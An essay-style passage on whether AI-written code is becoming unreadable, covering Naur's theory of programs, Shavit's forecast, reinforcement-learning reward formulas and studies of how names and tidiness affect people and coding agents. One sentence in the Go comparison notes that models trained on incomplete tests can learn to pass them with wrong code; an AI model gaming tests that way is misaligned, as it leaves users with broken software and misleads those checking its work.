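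Brain imaging gives another reason to expect that the value of names depends on the task. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) scanned 24 adults who knew Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. The participants either read a short program and predicted its output or solved the same problem described in ordinary sentences. Comparing the two tasks let the researchers separate reading code from other work, such as doing the arithmetic in it.

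Code strongly activated a network of brain regions that people also use for mathematics, logic and holding things in memory. The regions that process language responded only weakly to Python, and no more to ScratchJr than to meaningless made-up words. Replacing the English names in half of the Python programs with Japanese ones did not change the response in the language regions, whether or not the participants knew any Japanese.

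Names can still matter. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the participants may have paid little attention to what the names meant because they did not need the meanings to find the answer. A name like lateFee is better than f when someone has to compare a program with something outside it, such as a customer's contract, and nobody in the scanner had to do that.

Comparisons between different pieces of code are harder to interpret than experiments that change one thing in the same code. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study*, a paper for a 2026 conference on program comprehension, finds that code length correlates strongly with the measures earlier researchers used for how hard code is to understand, so some earlier results may reflect length. The paper also finds that comments tend to occur in large, complex code, so a researcher who compared code with and without comments might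 conclude that comments make code harder to read.

Most of this evidence comes from small programs. Pennington used programs of 200 lines, and in 1995 von Mayrhauser and Vans knew of only one experiment on the elements of comprehension that used more than 40,000 lines. Large programs are probably difficult in ways that don't show up in a page of code. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, warn that maintainers make mistakes when they rely on purely local clues. In the billing program, a programmer might have given customers five days' grace by subtracting 5 from the number of days and passing the result to lateFee. Although every name in lateFee is good and every line is conventional, a maintainer who reads only that function will believe that the company charges people from day 31, when it charges them from day 36.

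### Naur's theory of a program

A maintainer could discover the five days' grace by reading more code. But in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that some of what a maintainer needs isn't in the code or any other document. He thought that programmers' main product is the knowledge in their own heads and that the code and its documentation are secondary, and he rejected the common view that programmers produce texts.

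His main example is a compiler that a team he calls group A had written for a programming language. It worked very well. Group B then had to write a compiler for a slightly extended version of the language, to run on another computer, and decided to start from group A's. Group A gave them the full program text with annotations, a great deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B sent its proposals for adding the extensions to group A for review.

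In several major cases, group B ignored facilities that the compiler's structure offered and that the documentation discussed at length. They proposed patches instead, which in Naur's words "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". Group A noticed at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. With this help, group B finished the compiler. Other programmers in group B's organisation then took it over without advice from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that all sorts of additions had made it useless.

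Naur also describes a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full-time for several years, starting during its design. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly ran into problems because they hadn't understood the documentation properly. The fault-finders could solve these problems easily.

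Naur described what group A and the fault-finders had as a theory, in the sense used by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. Having a theory takes more than knowing general principles. A person who has Newton's theory of mechanics knows that force equals mass times acceleration, but can also see that the law applies to both pendulums and planets, and can recognise new cases.

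A programmer who has the theory of a program can, according to Naur, do three things that go beyond what the documents contain:

- **Relate the program to the world.** For each part of the text, they can say what it corresponds to in the world, and for anything in the world, how the program handles it, if it does. In the billing program, they would know that the balance excludes amounts a customer is disputing, and why nobody thought it necessary to include them.
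- **Justify each part.** They can say why the code is as it is. They may cite design rules or calculations, but Naur points out that somebody still had to judge which rules were relevant.
- **Respond to demands for change.** If the company starts renting out equipment and wants to charge for late returns, they can judge whether a late return is enough like a late bill for the program to treat them the same way.

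Naur's claim that documents can't fully convey a theory depends mostly on the last of these. To change a program well, someone has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur thought that people can't write down criteria for such similarities, just as they can't write down rules for recognising a face or a tune. Several changes may produce the required behaviour, but some extend the design naturally while others are patches, and only someone who has the theory can tell the difference. This also explains how group B could read about facilities in the documentation and still not see that they applied to its own problem.

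Naur therefore held that a program can die while it still runs. It is alive as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes, and it dies when that team breaks up. Its owners may not notice until they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. New programmers can keep it alive if they work closely with people who already have the theory, much as people learn a musical instrument under a teacher. Naur called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible". He advised owners of a dead program to throw away the text and let a new team solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more than reviving the old program, and possibly less.

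### Can people rebuild a theory from what others left behind?

If Naur is right, Parnas's modules and Knuth's explanations can make the theory of a program easier to acquire, but they cannot replace the people who have it. Group A's compiler deteriorated despite its good structure. Tidy code would not be enough for a program that coding agents wrote and nobody has read, either, because there would be no equivalent of group A to ask.

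Still, programmers take over unfamiliar systems all the time, often after everyone who built them has left. Besides the code, they usually have a version history, which records who made each change and when, often with a short explanation. If the entry that introduced the 30 days reads "agreed with hospital group, see contract", a newcomer has the reason. A test that expects no fee on day 30 and a fee on day 31 shows that somebody chose that boundary on purpose. Newcomers can also experiment, for instance by changing 30 to 45 and seeing which tests fail. This resembles the practice Naur recommended for learners, but without a supervisor.

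Naur's evidence doesn't rule this out. In the compiler case, members of the team whose design was at stake judged group B's proposals and reported the later decay. We also don't know how group B would have done after another year with the code. Naur complained that nobody had tested programming methods in properly controlled experiments, but he supported his own view with two cases he had experienced or heard about from people involved.

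Naur's philosophical argument also has a gap, because a text can help someone build a theory that it does not fully state. Even if nobody can write down how to recognise a case where Newton's laws apply, students learn to do it partly from textbooks, by working through examples until they can handle new ones. Naur comes close to admitting this when he says that revival is "at best costly" and may produce a theory that differs from the original. So a new team can build some theory of an old program, and it only needs to be good enough for the changes they have to make. Naur's warning still applies, because a team whose theory doesn't quite fit the text may make changes that conflict with the text. He also thought that owners would rarely need to revive an entirely dead program, since they would normally find someone who knew at least part of the theory.

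Coding agents have revived this dispute. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) claims the opposite of Naur. It argues that because agents remember nothing from one session to the next, a program's theory has to live outside their minds, mainly in the code, where people can also inspect and run it. This is a good reason to write down as much as possible, but it doesn't show that all of the theory can be put in the code. Naur could agree that the part in the code is the part we can check. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) gives natural language a larger role, introducing a programming language in the tradition of Knuth's. It holds that well-written prose is a highly effective way to convey a program's theory. Group B's experience casts some doubt on this view, since they had plenty of prose about the design, although we can't tell how well group A had written it.

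The blogger codepoetics takes a more moderate position in *Holding A Theory*, and it seems closer to the evidence. The post argues that a program transmits part of its theory through traces in the text. On this account, AI models lack a theory of the program, so they tend to extend it in odd ways, but they are extremely good at following the traces. For human readers, the reading experiments fit this account quite well. Beacons, conventions and names are traces that help a reader guess what the author had in mind, and they work best when the two share a background.

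A maintainer can trace code back to a decision only if somebody made one. When a person wrote the 30 into lateFee, they had a reason, even if nobody recorded it. If an agent chose 30 because many billing programs use it, and nobody checked, then the company never decided when to charge its customers. A maintainer could read the function and search its whole history without finding a reason specific to the company, because there never was one. The person who asked for the feature might supply a reason afterwards, if they know the business and notice that there is something to decide. Researchers have begun to run experiments on how much of a theory of the program people build while they direct agents.

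## Is AI-written code becoming unreadable?

People who read unfamiliar code rely on names, familiar fragments and conventions that they share with its author. AI models mostly follow the same conventions because they learned to program from code that people wrote. Nir Shavit thinks this similarity will not last, and forecasts that AI will write programs that people largely cannot understand.

### Shavit's forecast

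In the essay that MIT CSAIL published in October 2026, Shavit agrees that today's AI tools produce clean code with tidy names and sensibly arranged modules. He thinks they do this because they imitate people. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, but later trained by playing millions of games against themselves and came to make moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects that once developers train coding models to get results rather than to imitate, the models will similarly find constructions that "work well and read terribly".

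He calls such programs algorithmic objects. People will be able to observe what they do, but looking inside will take a lot of work and may not teach anyone much. Computer science would then become more like physics and less like engineering. To find out when the billing program charges a late fee, for example, someone would run it for bills 29, 30 and 31 days late and see that the fee first appears on day 31.

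Shavit does not think people will miss readable code. Managers already use work they haven't fully checked, based on a rough estimate of how good the programmer is. And a company can always bring back the AI that wrote a program to analyse or change it, so comments for human maintainers are no longer worth the effort. This is an answer to Naur, whose group B needed help from the compiler's designers. But it only works if the model, which starts each session with no memory of the last, can reconstruct why the code is the way it is.

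Shavit expects AI-written code to be readable at this stage, so its readability today doesn't refute him. His argument depends on what happens when developers change what they train models to do.

### What a training score leaves out

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection that includes a lot of code. This is the imitation stage. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes many programs, a computer runs and scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring programs more likely in future. A simple score for a program p could be:

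```
R(p) = share of tests that p passes − c × running time of p
```

Here c sets how much speed matters. The score has no term for readability, so f and lateFee, which compile to the same instructions, get the same score. A version with the false name earlyDiscount would get that score too.

It doesn't follow that the model will start to write f. In one common form of this training, developers also penalise the model for moving away from its earlier habits. Let π₀(p) be the probability that the model writes p after imitation alone, π(p) the probability after reinforcement learning, and β the strength of the penalty. If the training works perfectly, then:

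```
π(lateFee)     π₀(lateFee)
----------  =  -----------  ×  e^((R(lateFee) − R(f)) / β)
   π(f)           π₀(f)
```

Suppose that after imitation the model writes lateFee 50 times as often as f. Since the scores are equal, the last factor is 1, and the model still writes lateFee 50 times as often. The human habit remains because the score doesn't penalize it.

The result changes if the less readable program scores even slightly higher. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes time and money to produce. If developers deduct a little for each one, f may score better because its names are shorter. If the scores differ by 0.05 and β is 0.01, the last factor is about 1/148, and the model now writes f three times as often as lateFee. The same could happen if an obscure arrangement of the steps ran faster. So Shavit's mechanism requires a score that rewards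 something at readability's expense, not just one that ignores readability.

Speed and brevity conflict with readability in some programs. But in most of a billing program, nobody would notice if the code ran a microsecond faster, and shorter names wouldn't speed it up because the compiler removes them. Model developers can also include readability in the training reward, for instance by having people rate the code. Whether models keep writing for human readers is therefore partly a commercial decision.

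The comparison with Go has another weakness. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can play against itself and always get a correct score. With code, somebody has to decide, for example, whether a late fee should start on day 30 or day 31, and write a test for it. A model that trains on incomplete tests can become very good at passing them with code that does the wrong thing. Code, unlike a Go move, may also have to be revised the following year because a law has changed.

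### How current AI-written code compares

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent comparisons with human code. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for files with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", up to the end of 2025. They found 19,816 files and identified the part of each file that the comment referred to. Then they looked for human-written code of similar length in the same project and language, from before the project's first known use of AI. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other small units, and for 7,471 whole files.

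Mao and colleagues compared AI-written and human-written code on 77 measures, such as how deeply conditions and loops are nested. Many of the structural differences were statistically significant, as expected with so many samples, but small. About 14% of the lines in AI-written code duplicated other code, compared with 28% in human-written code. An automatic checker raised 10.0 warnings per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human-written code. The most common warnings in both groups were about unused values and code that never runs, which also confuse readers. AI-written files contained more comments, but this comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers had found those files by looking for comments.

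The study describes code that people chose to keep. A function that a developer got from ChatGPT, couldn't follow and deleted would not be in the sample. Developers may also have edited the code, and those who openly credit an AI tool may not be typical. The researchers checked 100 functions by hand and judged 87 to be AI-generated. *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, another 2026 study, identifies AI's contributions more reliably by using the records that tools such as Claude and Copilot leave in a project's version history.

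Over the following 30 and 90 days, developers changed AI-written code more often than human-written code. AI-written code also went an average of 28 days before someone other than its author changed it, compared with 11 days for human-written code. This delay may mean that colleagues were reluctant to touch code they found hard to follow. But the researchers took the human code from periods when a project was barely growing or shrinking, and did not restrict the AI-written code in this way. The human code may have needed fewer changes because less was going on.

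Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, tested the readability of unedited AI-written code. They gave five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, descriptions of 2,735 Python programming tasks and compared the results with functions that people had written for the same tasks before 2022. They measured readability with an automatic score based on features such as line length, naming, and whether comments match the code. They had fitted the score to 360 pieces of code that people had rated, and it agreed with those ratings about three-quarters of the time.

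The models' code scored higher than the human code in 57% of comparisons for functions from real projects and in 51% for programming puzzles. Both results are close to even, especially with such a rough measure. Less readable human code tended to lack comments or a consistent style, while less readable AI-written code was often needlessly complicated or had comments that repeated the code. In one example, a comment about checking whether a number is greater than 0 appears just above the line `if x > 0`. Ye and colleagues also found that adding style instructions to short requests made the models' code more readable.

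A Brazilian study, Dantas and Maia's *Code readability assessment and improvement*, was more favourable to AI. It compared answers to Java programming questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek with human answers from the website Stack Overflow. Two people checked that the answers fitted the questions, which left 327 questions and 1,635 pieces of code. The code-checking tool SonarLint raised 1,458 warnings related to readability, or about nine for every ten pieces. The AI answers often had fewer of these problems than the human ones. However, people on Stack Overflow often write just enough code to illustrate a point, so their answers are a weak standard for comparison. Dantas and Maia also acknowledge that developers ignore many of the warnings such tools raise, and make some improvements that the tools can't detect.

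These studies measure how readable the code is, but not whether agents try to make it readable. Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, collected 1,382,314 commits by five coding agents. A commit is a saved set of changes with a short message that describes them. Only 4,115 of the messages, or 0.3%, contained a word such as "readability" or "clarity". This count misses readability changes described in other words, such as "rename variable", and includes some changes that aren't to code, such as making a manual clearer. The study has no matching figure for people, and agents mostly do what they are asked to do. The 0.3% is therefore evidence that agents seldom give readability as a reason for a change, but it doesn't show that they neglect it.

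Horikawa and colleagues measured the code before and after 403 of those commits that changed Python files. The maintainability index, which combines the code's length with measures of its complexity, got worse in 56% of cases. The number of possible paths through the code rose in 43% and fell in only 10%. Some of this may be an artefact, because code can become longer and clearer at once, for instance when a programmer moves a confusing calculation into a well-named function. The median drop in the index was also only 0.12 on a scale of 100. Still, the results don't show agents simplifying code when they try to make it readable, and this fits the tendency towards needless complexity that Ye's team saw.

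All of this suggests that AI-written code was about as readable as human code up to early 2026, at least in small pieces and by automatic measures. It also counts against a simple version of Shavit's argument, because companies had already trained such models with reinforcement learning and the models still wrote code in a human style. It offers little evidence about models released since.

### Signs of change in newer models

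Armin Ronacher thinks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differs from earlier models. In *Astra for Coding* (2026), he describes letting it work on an experimental version of Python for 35 hours without supervision. It added 75,000 lines of code, none of which he considered valuable. When he ran similar experiments with earlier models, they usually stopped sooner and left something imperfect but digestible.

Some of the code had almost no spaces or line breaks. Elsewhere, the model put functions in a list and called them by number, as in `_task_accelerator[6](task)`. A reader has to find the list and count to learn what number 6 does. In the billing program, this would be like replacing `lateFee` with `billing[6]`. Assembly language replaced this kind of numbering with names.

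Ronacher suspects a cause much like the token penalty above. Agents often write small throwaway programs, for example to search or edit files, that nobody needs to read. If training rewards the model for keeping these short, it could also learn to cramp code that people want to keep. He found that two of the cramped tests took 10% fewer tokens than the same tests with normal spacing. He saw the problem mostly in tests and in code embedded in other code, which resemble throwaway programs. This fits his explanation, but he has no inside knowledge of how OpenAI trained the model.

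His account is one developer's experience, and an unsupervised rewrite of a programming language is an extreme case, although he says he saw the same habits in ordinary work. Other programmers may value the same tendency. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), the programmer George Hotz reports giving several models the first week's assignment from a university course. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was the only one to pass every hidden test, and its code was a third as long as that of three competitors. The code could be shorter because it crams more into each line or because the solution is simpler. If the solution is simpler, the newer model may avoid the needless complexity of older ones.

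### Code for AI chips

The most striking reports of code that people can't follow concern kernels. A kernel is a program that performs one kind of calculation, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, on a graphics processor or a similar chip. The chip can do thousands of multiplications at once but spends much of its time waiting for data, so the programmer has to plan where to store each block of numbers and when the chip should fetch it. The textbook method for multiplying two tables takes a few lines of code, but a version that uses the chip fully may take thousands, most of which handle timing and storage rather than arithmetic.

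We would expect Shavit's mechanism to work best here. A computer can check a kernel's results against those of a slow, simple version and measure its speed exactly, and a small gain in speed can save a lot of money. AI companies have also handed much of this work to AI. Anthropic says that its model Claude Mythos Preview wrote almost all the kernels needed to run one model's prompt processing on a new AMD chip (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). The job took about three days, while similar work had taken up to 12 months.

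*AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* (Tangermann, 2026) relays two reports that engineers no longer understand AI-written code. In an October 2026 *Business Insider* article, Jeremy Nixon said that some engineers could not make sense of what AI produced. Nixon founded a company that makes software for optimising chips, so he knows the field but also has a commercial interest in it. In an interview, Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI engineers had scrolled through an AI-written kernel with him and his colleagues. He got the impression that the engineers had "no idea" what it did, although they knew the hardware and the general concepts well. He added that the AI tested the kernel and that the code was correct and fast.

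Both are anecdotes, and the second is an onlooker's impression. In SemiAnalysis's article *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) describe a visit to see OpenAI's new chip, Jalapeño, running models that included one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nanos probably saw the kernel on this visit, since it was for DeepSeek's model. OpenAI had no kernel of that type until SemiAnalysis's benchmark required one, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote it without help from the company's kernel engineers. So the people who showed it to the visitors may never have had a reason to study it. A hardware engineer opening a colleague's 3,000-line kernel for the first time might be just as lost. A kernel specialist would have to spend a few days on the code before we could tell whether it was unreadable or just hadn't been read.

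Shan and colleagues describe a design choice in OpenAI's Jalapeño chip that may matter more in the long run. On many AI chips, the program explicitly moves data into fast memory. Jalapeño instead has to predict which data will be needed and fetch it early enough, which makes its behaviour harder to reason about. The article suggests that OpenAI could accept this because Codex can do the tedious work of finding a kernel that performs well. If that's right, the company made the chip itself somewhat harder for people to program, and better names in the code can't fix that.

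An earlier case shows that people can sometimes understand what a machine has found even when the machine did not imitate human programmers. AlphaDev, which Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2023, built sorting routines one processor instruction at a time, as if making moves in a game. Its score depended on whether the routine sorted correctly and how fast it ran, not on readability. It found a way to sort three numbers in 17 instructions instead of the best human version's 18, and five numbers in 42 instead of 46.

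The new code looked strange at first, but the researchers studied the routines and found that the idea behind them was simple. One step in the human version found the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step had already made sure that B was no larger than C, so it was enough to find the smaller of A and B. Anyone can follow this once someone has pointed it out, but generations of programmers had missed it. The team translated the routines into C++, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted them.

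AlphaDev's routines were tiny, and a 3,000-line kernel may contain hundreds of such tricks that depend on one another. But AlphaDev still shows that people can understand code a machine found by self-play, so the analogy with chess and Go can mislead. A move in Go may be hard to explain because its value depends on a vast number of possible continuations, while many shortcuts in code have a short justification that people can find if they look for it.

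### How much of the forecast has evidence

Shavit's claims about style and about understanding need different evidence. There is some early evidence for the claim about style. The training mechanism is plausible, and Ronacher's examples look like what it would produce. But this damage is mostly in the natural channel, and much of it can be repaired. A formatting tool can quickly restore spaces and line breaks. Replacing `billing[6]` with a name takes more work, but a person or a model can do it by looking up the function the number refers to.

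The claim that people will be unable to understand programs even with great effort concerns the formal channel, and the evidence for it is much weaker. That evidence is second-hand remarks about kernels, which were also hard to read when people wrote them. A better test would be to ask experienced programmers to find defects in programs that do the same job equally well but were written by successive models, and to measure whether this takes longer with each generation. Running the test only on ordinary business software would also show whether the difficulty is spreading beyond kernels.

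Shavit's claim that people will test programs rather than read them is better supported. OpenAI checks its kernels with automatic tests and handles them much as programmers handle assembly code, and SemiAnalysis judged the chip partly by whether models running on it still answered a set of maths problems correctly. These teams work this way because it is quick and the results are good, and they would have the same reasons even if the code were perfectly clear.

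### More code than people can read

Code can also go unread because there is too much of it. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, reports that its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Merging means adding code to the shared version of a program. The figure is a poor measure of useful work, since it includes tests and rewritten code, but the amount of code is what matters to someone who has to review it.

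Suppose a team in 2024 spent one hour a day reading each engineer's changes. Reading eight times as much code with the same care would take eight hours, a full working day. Better names would help only a little. Even if all the code had changed from single-letter to whole-word names since 2024, and the 19% gain in speed from Hofmeister's experiment held for all reading, it would still take almost seven hours.

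Agents' habits may make this worse. In the commits that Horikawa's team studied, changes meant to improve readability made the code longer 72% of the time. A longer function may be easier to follow by itself but still give people more code to read each day. Mao's team, however, found that commits with AI-written code were smaller than human ones and changed fewer files. Their data ended in 2025 and came from developers who had mostly used chatbots for local edits. By contrast, Ronacher's unsupervised agent averaged about 950 new lines per commit.

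The two causes also differ in how far they depend on AI companies. OpenAI could reward Astra for clear code, and a future version might stop using the numbered lists. That would not help a team that still has one hour a day for code review and eight times as much to read. If the team reads as carefully as before, seven-eighths of the new code will go into the program unread.

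## Do AI models need readable code too?

Coding agents have to read code before they change it, and their users pay for the tokens they read and write. If agents make fewer mistakes with lateFee than with f, or need fewer tokens to find it, a company has a financial reason to keep its code readable even if no person ever reads it. Shavit's case against writing comments is also weaker if AI models need them.

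### Renaming experiments

The simplest test is to change the names in a program without changing its behaviour and see whether a model's answers get worse. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) did this with two collections of Python code. ClassEval contains classes, which bundle data with the functions that use it, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contests. Four models summarised the code with the original names and with obscured ones, and GPT-4o scored the summaries out of 100.

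| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, renamed | Contest code, original names | Contest code, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One of the classes implemented the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o explained the game and how a player wins it when the code had names like MinesweeperGame and check_won. Without those names, it described line by line how the program updates a grid and increases neighbouring numbers, and never mentioned a game.

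Contest code loses little because its names carry little information. The median variable name is about two characters long, compared with eight in ClassEval, and the steps often reveal the purpose. One contest function pairs the first letter of a text with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, then replaces both letters in each pair with whichever comes earlier in the alphabet. The result reads the same in both directions, whatever the variables are called. By contrast, even a person has to guess the purpose of f, so a poor summary of it doesn't indicate a weakness specific to AI models.

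Renaming also made models worse at predicting a program's output, which should depend only on the formal channel. In a first test, the share of correct predictions fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on contest code. Le and Pham's team then repeated the test with more complex programs and several kinds of names. With placeholders such as var1, most of the drops were smaller, and Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better on ClassEval than with the original names. On contest code, names made of long rows of similar-looking characters lowered accuracy the most, taking Llama from 80.2% to 56.4%. Part of that drop may have come from the names being easy to confuse with one another, rather than from lost meaning.

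Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) went further and tested misleading names. Their procedure, Face/Off, replaces a program's names with those from an unrelated program, as if someone had renamed lateFee to earlyDiscount. The models generally did worse as names became less informative, and with misleading names their answers often shifted towards the false meaning. Neither different instructions nor additional training eliminated the problem. Names mattered less when a model could find the answer in the surrounding code, such as when identifying a value's type. The larger models in the study, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may be harder to mislead.

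People can be misled by names too. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked seven small models to predict the outputs of 20 short functions, as 50 computer science students had done in an earlier study. Uninformative names made little difference. The students' accuracy went from 40.5% to 38.7%, and the best model's from 63.8% to 64.2%. This agrees with the brain-imaging study, in which names hardly mattered to people who only had to work out an output. Misleading names reduced the best model's accuracy to 51.8%, but the students' only to 38.0%. The most experienced students improved from 40.5% to 55.6%, but that group was small and the improvement may be due to chance.

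The study also found that models trained to reason step by step tended to fail on the functions that the students found hard, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while the other models showed no such pattern. This is modest evidence that some difficulties come from the code itself rather than from the kind of reader. All the models were far smaller than those behind leading coding agents, with at most about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

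### Meaning or memory?

A name can help a model because it describes the code or because the model has seen it before. *When Names Disappear* contains some evidence for the second explanation. The researchers gave models new inputs for programs from the published collections. On contest code with its original names, GPT-4o gave the old input's output in 13 cases, compared with two when the names were misleading. The original names had apparently helped the model recall memorised answers.

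In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in coding agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from well-known Python projects, but consistently replaced the parts of each name in the code with other English words, so that QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. This alone lowered the success rates of three models by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points. When the researchers also reworded the problems, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. The researchers broke down the extra steps taken by two of the models and found that over 80% were spent exploring the project. For one bug in the web framework Django, the agent took 217 steps instead of 37 and submitted the same fix.

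Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 110 problems that were newer than the model GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with the original names and with the disguised ones, but it read 22% more tokens when the names were disguised. Much of the advantage of the original names on the older problems therefore probably came from memory. The test could easily have missed a moderate effect, though, because it used only one model, which solved few of the problems. LedgerSuite is also a worse name than QuerySet for a set of database queries, so the extra reading may be due to poor names as much as to unfamiliar ones.

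No model has memorised a company's private billing program, so an agent working on it depends on what it can read. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, imitated this situation by inventing four software libraries and asking models to convert code from each library's old version to its new one. In 154 attempts without the documentation or the code, no model met any of the 12 requirements. When the prompt contained the rules and the code, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine. The team also renamed every part of Pydantic, a real library for checking data, and had seven models convert code for it from memory. In 66 of 70 attempts, the converted code passed the same 24 of 79 tests. We would expect this if the models had memorised much the same things about Pydantic and the new names made part of that knowledge useless.

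Agents also need comments and documentation to be correct. When a written coding standard contradicted working code, the agents followed the standard in all 39 of Mohammadi's trials, even where this made the code worse. If someone changes the 30 in lateFee to 60 without updating the comment, an agent might well change it back to 30 to match the comment.

### Does tidy code help coding agents?

Names are only part of what makes code readable. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 meant to reflect how hard code is for people to understand. They asked models to tidy up 5,000 Python files from programming contests without changing what the programs did, then ran tests to check whether the programs still worked. Five medium-sized models broke files scoring at least 9 less often than lower-scoring files. Qwen3-Coder,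 the most reliable of the five, broke 19% of the higher-scoring files and 28% of the rest.

The figures were 13% and 16% for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 4% and 5% for the agent Claude Code, which used the same model. Both differences could be due to chance, but the team tested these two on only 1,000 files and might have missed a small effect. Claude Code also often made only safe changes, such as renaming variables. The healthy and unhealthy files were different programs, so the unhealthy ones may have solved harder problems. Tornhill and Borg both work for CodeScene, which sells the score.

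*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compares how a coding agent performs on clean and messy versions of the same six projects. For three of the projects, agents made clean code messier by merging functions, duplicating logic and adding code that never runs. For the other three, agents cleaned up messy code. Tests checked that both versions of each project behaved the same way. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 runs.

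The agent passed 91.3% of the tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, so clean code did not make it more successful. On clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The savings came mostly from tasks that involved several modules. In a project called commons-bcel, the cleanup had split two functions of several hundred lines into small ones with descriptive names, so the agent could search for the right one. It read 35% fewer tokens on a task there.

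Depending on the task, the agent read anywhere from 47% fewer to 44% more tokens on clean code than on messy code, and it read more on 11 of the 27 main tasks. Splitting a long function can make each piece clearer but give the agent more places to look. Six control tasks involved only code that was the same in both versions, and on those the agent still read 3.8% more tokens in the clean project, so a 7% difference is not far above the noise. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, whose code-checking tool defined what counted as clean.

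If the 7% is real, a company that spends $10,000 a month on coding agents would save about $700 a month by keeping its code clean. That might pay for an agent to tidy the code occasionally, but not for a programmer to do it. The financial incentive to keep code tidy looks weak so far. The incentive to keep good names may be stronger, because the messy versions in this study still had many good names.

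### Shorter text can cost more

A penalty for each token might train models to write short names, but other agents may read each name hundreds of times. If they use extra tokens to work out what it means, the short name uses more tokens overall than a longer, clearer one would.

Ustynov (2026), in *Beyond Human-Readable*, reports a small experiment on this with a log, which is a file where a program records what happens while it runs. The log contained 200 made-up events from an online shop. In the readable version, one entry was "Payment failed for order #4521: insufficient funds". In the compressed version it was:

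```
|E|PS|pf|o=4521|rs=insuf_funds
```

Compression reduced the log by 17%, from 8,072 tokens to 6,695. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered the same five questions about each version, but the session with the compressed log took 31,600 tokens, 67% more than the 18,900 with the readable log. Excluding the log itself, the model used about 10,800 tokens with the readable version and 24,900 with the compressed one. It used some of those 24,900 tokens trying to work out unexplained abbreviations.

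This is weak evidence, because it comes from one session per format with one model. In Trivedi and Schmitt's study, the run that read the most tokens out of ten identical runs typically read 2.5 times as many as the run that read the fewest, a larger difference than Ustynov found. Coding tasks may vary more than questions about a log, but without repeated sessions we can't tell how much of the 67% is chance. The result could also reverse with a longer log. If working out the abbreviations takes about 14,000 tokens regardless of the log's length, a log ten times as long would save enough tokens to make up for it. The experiment also tested only a log, which is a list of events, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone compressed the names in a program.

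### Languages designed for AI models

*AI Coders Are Among Us* (2024) proposed giving programming languages a grammar for AI models instead of people, to save tokens. Some programmers have since recommended very concise languages for the same reason. J, a successor to Iverson's APL, did best in one comparison that Dan Luu discusses, with solutions averaging only 70 tokens. Luu objects that anything a program can do in 70 tokens is trivial.

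For a harder test, Luu had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a decoder for the compression format zstd and a copy of the document converter Pandoc in many languages. J's advantage disappeared. Obscure languages and assembly language tended to do badly, while popular languages gave somewhat more correct and cheaper results. He suspects that AI companies put less effort into training models on obscure languages, and he warns against drawing strong conclusions from two tasks.

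Other comparisons also favour familiar languages, mainly on cost. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), five models solved 100 problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Success rates were similar, but languages with less training data took significantly more tokens than Python. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), agents wrote 34 chess programs in 17 languages. They produced at least one working program in every language, but the cost rose sharply as the languages became more exotic.

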